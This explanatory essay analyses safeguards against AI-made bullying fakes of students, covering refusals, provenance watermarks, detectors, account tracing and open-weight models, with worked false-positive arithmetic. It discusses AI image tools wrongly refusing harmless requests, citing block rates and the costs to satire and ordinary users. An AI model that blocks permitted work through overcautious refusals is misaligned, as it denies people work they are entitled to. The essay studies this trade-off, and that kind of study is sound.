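Safety tests often avoid the problem of telling jokes from attacks by ignoring context. In image tasks for *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, human graders had to judge only the final picture and were told not to accept humor or a cartoon style as an excuse. The rule makes sense for a graphic wound, which is just as graphic in a cartoon. It would fail for a picture of a classmate in a silly scene, because it would either ban every joke or miss every attack that looks like one.

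The person in the clip can supply the missing information in advance through a consent system such as Sora's characters, or afterward through a report. The maker sometimes reveals it by typing "she'll never live this down". Without information from either person, a tool can still refuse scenes that would be harmful in nearly any relationship. A realistic picture of a private person stealing, shouting a slur or aiming a gun at a school has few innocent uses. Tools could therefore refuse most fake evidence of wrongdoing and most fake threats, and require the depicted person's consent for images or videos that mock them.

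### What refusing too much would cost

Refusals also affect people who mean no harm. OpenAI says people create more than 3 billion pictures a week with its image tools, according to The Next Web. At that volume, a filter that wrongly blocked 1 percent of pictures would stop 30 million a week. In OpenAI's tests of Sora 2, safety checks blocked between 0.9 and 5.4 percent of harmless videos, depending on the category.

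Nobody knows how many of the 3 billion pictures are bullying fakes. If it were one in 10,000, that would be 300,000 a week, and a filter that caught half of them would stop 150,000. With a false alarm rate of 1 percent, it would also block 200 harmless pictures for every fake it stopped. If the filter checked only the 1 percent of pictures that showed a real person in an accusing, threatening or degrading scene, and all the fakes were among them, it would block about two harmless pictures for every fake it stopped. These rates are invented, but they show why the choice of pictures to check can matter more than the quality of the filter.

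Some wrong refusals also do more harm than others. A student who can't put his sister on a dinosaur for her birthday will be briefly annoyed. Someone who can't draw a president as a baby loses a piece of political satire, a much older and more valuable tradition than the face swap. Rules that protect only private people avoid most of the harm to satire. Wrong refusals can also send harmless users to tools with no safeguards, where some of them will later make something more harmful.

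On the other hand, inconveniencing several users seems justified if it spares one person weeks of trouble, at least when the picture is realistic and shows a private person doing something shameful or criminal. The case for refusing is much weaker for obvious jokes, where a tool could instead ask "Has this person agreed?" The answer wouldn't prove consent, but some students who hadn't thought about the question might stop.

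### Provenance marks and AI detectors

ChatGPT Images 2.5 marks where its images came from with metadata in the C2PA format, an industry standard for attaching a file's history to it, and with SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google DeepMind developed. Sora added a visible moving watermark to many videos, often with the creator's name.

Marks don't prevent anyone from making a fake. They are most useful against false evidence, because a deputy head who finds one on the stolen-money picture can stop asking the girl about the theft. They could also help police assess a fake threat more quickly. A mocking clip is just as mocking with a label, although a visible watermark naming the maker might discourage him from posting it.

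Metadata often disappears when an app saves a new copy of a file, and OpenAI added the watermark to make its marks more resilient. It hasn't published how often either mark survives as students pass a picture from phone to phone. A missing mark therefore proves little. Suppose a school thinks a picture is equally likely to be real or fake, and 40 percent of fakes still carry a readable mark. If the school finds no mark, the chance that the picture is fake falls from 50 to about 38 percent, which doesn't justify punishing anyone.

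A mark can also be misleading. If a student used an AI tool to brighten a genuine photo of a fight, the photo would carry the same mark as an invented one. The mark shows only that AI was used on the file, so the school still has to find out what the AI changed.

Detectors look for traces of AI in files without marks, and their accuracy depends heavily on the pictures they were trained on. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, found that detectors trained only on harmless pictures did worse on sexually explicit ones, while those trained on more varied pictures did better. A detector trained on high-quality images may similarly do worse on a blurry classroom photo that students have forwarded many times.

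Even a good detector's flags are often wrong when most pictures are real. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of real photos. If a school checks 200 pictures and 10 are fake, the detector will flag 9 of the fakes and 9 or 10 real pictures. About half of the flagged pictures would be real, so a school that acted on the result alone would accuse students of forgery when they had supplied real pictures.

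### Tracing and banning the maker

A company that keeps records can work out which account made a fake. For Sora, OpenAI had internal search tools that could match a video or its sound to its own output "with high accuracy", though it published no error rate. Tracing can't stop the first fake, but it is most useful against anonymous accounts that keep posting, false evidence, where identifying the maker helps clear the target, and threats, where the police need a name quickly.

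The usefulness of account records depends on the information users provide. Gradient Flow reports that most of the voice services in the Consumer Reports test collected very little information about their customers. If a service has only a student's newly created email address, police need further records from the email provider. Bans have the same weakness, since a banned student can open another account.

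Schools can't use these tools directly. Sora's search tool was internal, and companies usually give account records to police, not schools. They have good reason to, since the records contain everything a teenager has asked a chatbot and the school may suspect the wrong student. Companies could instead let anyone upload a file and learn only whether the company's software made it. That would have given the girl in the stolen-money picture the fact she needed without revealing anything about the boy.

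### Tools without safeguards

These safeguards don't help if the person making the fake uses a tool without them. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's controls. Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested five such image models, without external safety filters, on prompts for violent, sexual, hateful and other harmful pictures. People judged 1,500 of the resulting images. Depending on the category, between 34.5 percent (self-harm) and 89.2 percent (gore) were harmful. The researchers stress that a user needs only a consumer graphics card and no special expertise.

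The study didn't include harassment of a particular person, and the models worked from text, so it doesn't show how well they would copy a classmate's face from a photo. But the developer's refusals, age checks and account records don't apply to a model running on someone's own computer, and neither does output screening unless the user adds it.

Most fourteen-year-olds won't set up an AI model at home when an app does the same thing in seconds. The greater risk is that someone else builds an app on such a model without limits. That app still depends on companies such as app stores, payment services and advertising networks, which can refuse to do business with its developer. Regulators can put pressure on those companies more easily than on thousands of individual users.

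### How many fakes safeguards could prevent

A simple formula helps to judge what safeguards can achieve:

share prevented = covered tools × requests blocked × makers who do not switch

"Covered tools" is the share of attempted fakes that students start in a tool with safeguards. "Requests blocked" is the share of those attempts that the tool stops at any stage. "Makers who do not switch" is the share of blocked students who don't make the fake some other way. With invented values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, safeguards prevent 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 14 percent of attempted fakes.

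The table shows what happens when one input rises to its maximum and the others stay the same.

| Change | Share prevented |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Every tool has safeguards | 20% |
| Tools block every bullying request | 28% |
| No blocked maker switches | 35% |

Switching matters most here because it is the smallest of the inputs being multiplied, so raising it by a given amount increases the result more than raising any other input by the same amount. This is a problem for the companies, which control switching less than any other input.

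But a different input matters most if tools block far fewer than half of requests. At the 2.45 percent refusal rate that Zhu and colleagues measured, safeguards would prevent 0.7 percent of fakes. Even if no blocked student switched, they would prevent only 1.7 percent. At that refusal rate, companies would prevent many more fakes by blocking more requests than by reducing switching, which would become a concern only after they blocked more. The refusal rate excludes any requests blocked by output screening, so the true share of blocked requests could be higher.

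The inputs also affect each other. If the main tools become stricter, more students will hear about the ones that aren't. Raising the share of blocked requests from 0.5 to 0.9 would nearly double the share of fakes prevented if nothing else changed. But if the share of blocked students who give up fell from 0.4 to 0.25 at the same time, safeguards would prevent only about 16 percent of fakes.

Safeguards would help more with some of the four forms than others. Software can recognize a request to fake a theft or racist rant fairly easily, but a student who wants to get a classmate expelled has a strong reason to try another tool. A student who wants a laugh is more likely to give up if refused, but software can seldom tell that the joke is cruel. Safeguards would do little to prevent fake threats, because a typed message works just as well. They may work best against voice clones, because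 few students can imitate a principal convincingly without software, and a consent check would block nearly everyone without the principal's permission.

Nobody has measured how many students switch to another app when one blocks their request. The closure of Sora, a popular video tool, offers a rough test because every request to it began to fail on April 26, 2026. Regulators and helplines that log fakes by date, such as eSafety and Netsafe, could compare the number of video fakes in the months before and after. If the number barely changed, students had probably switched to another app.
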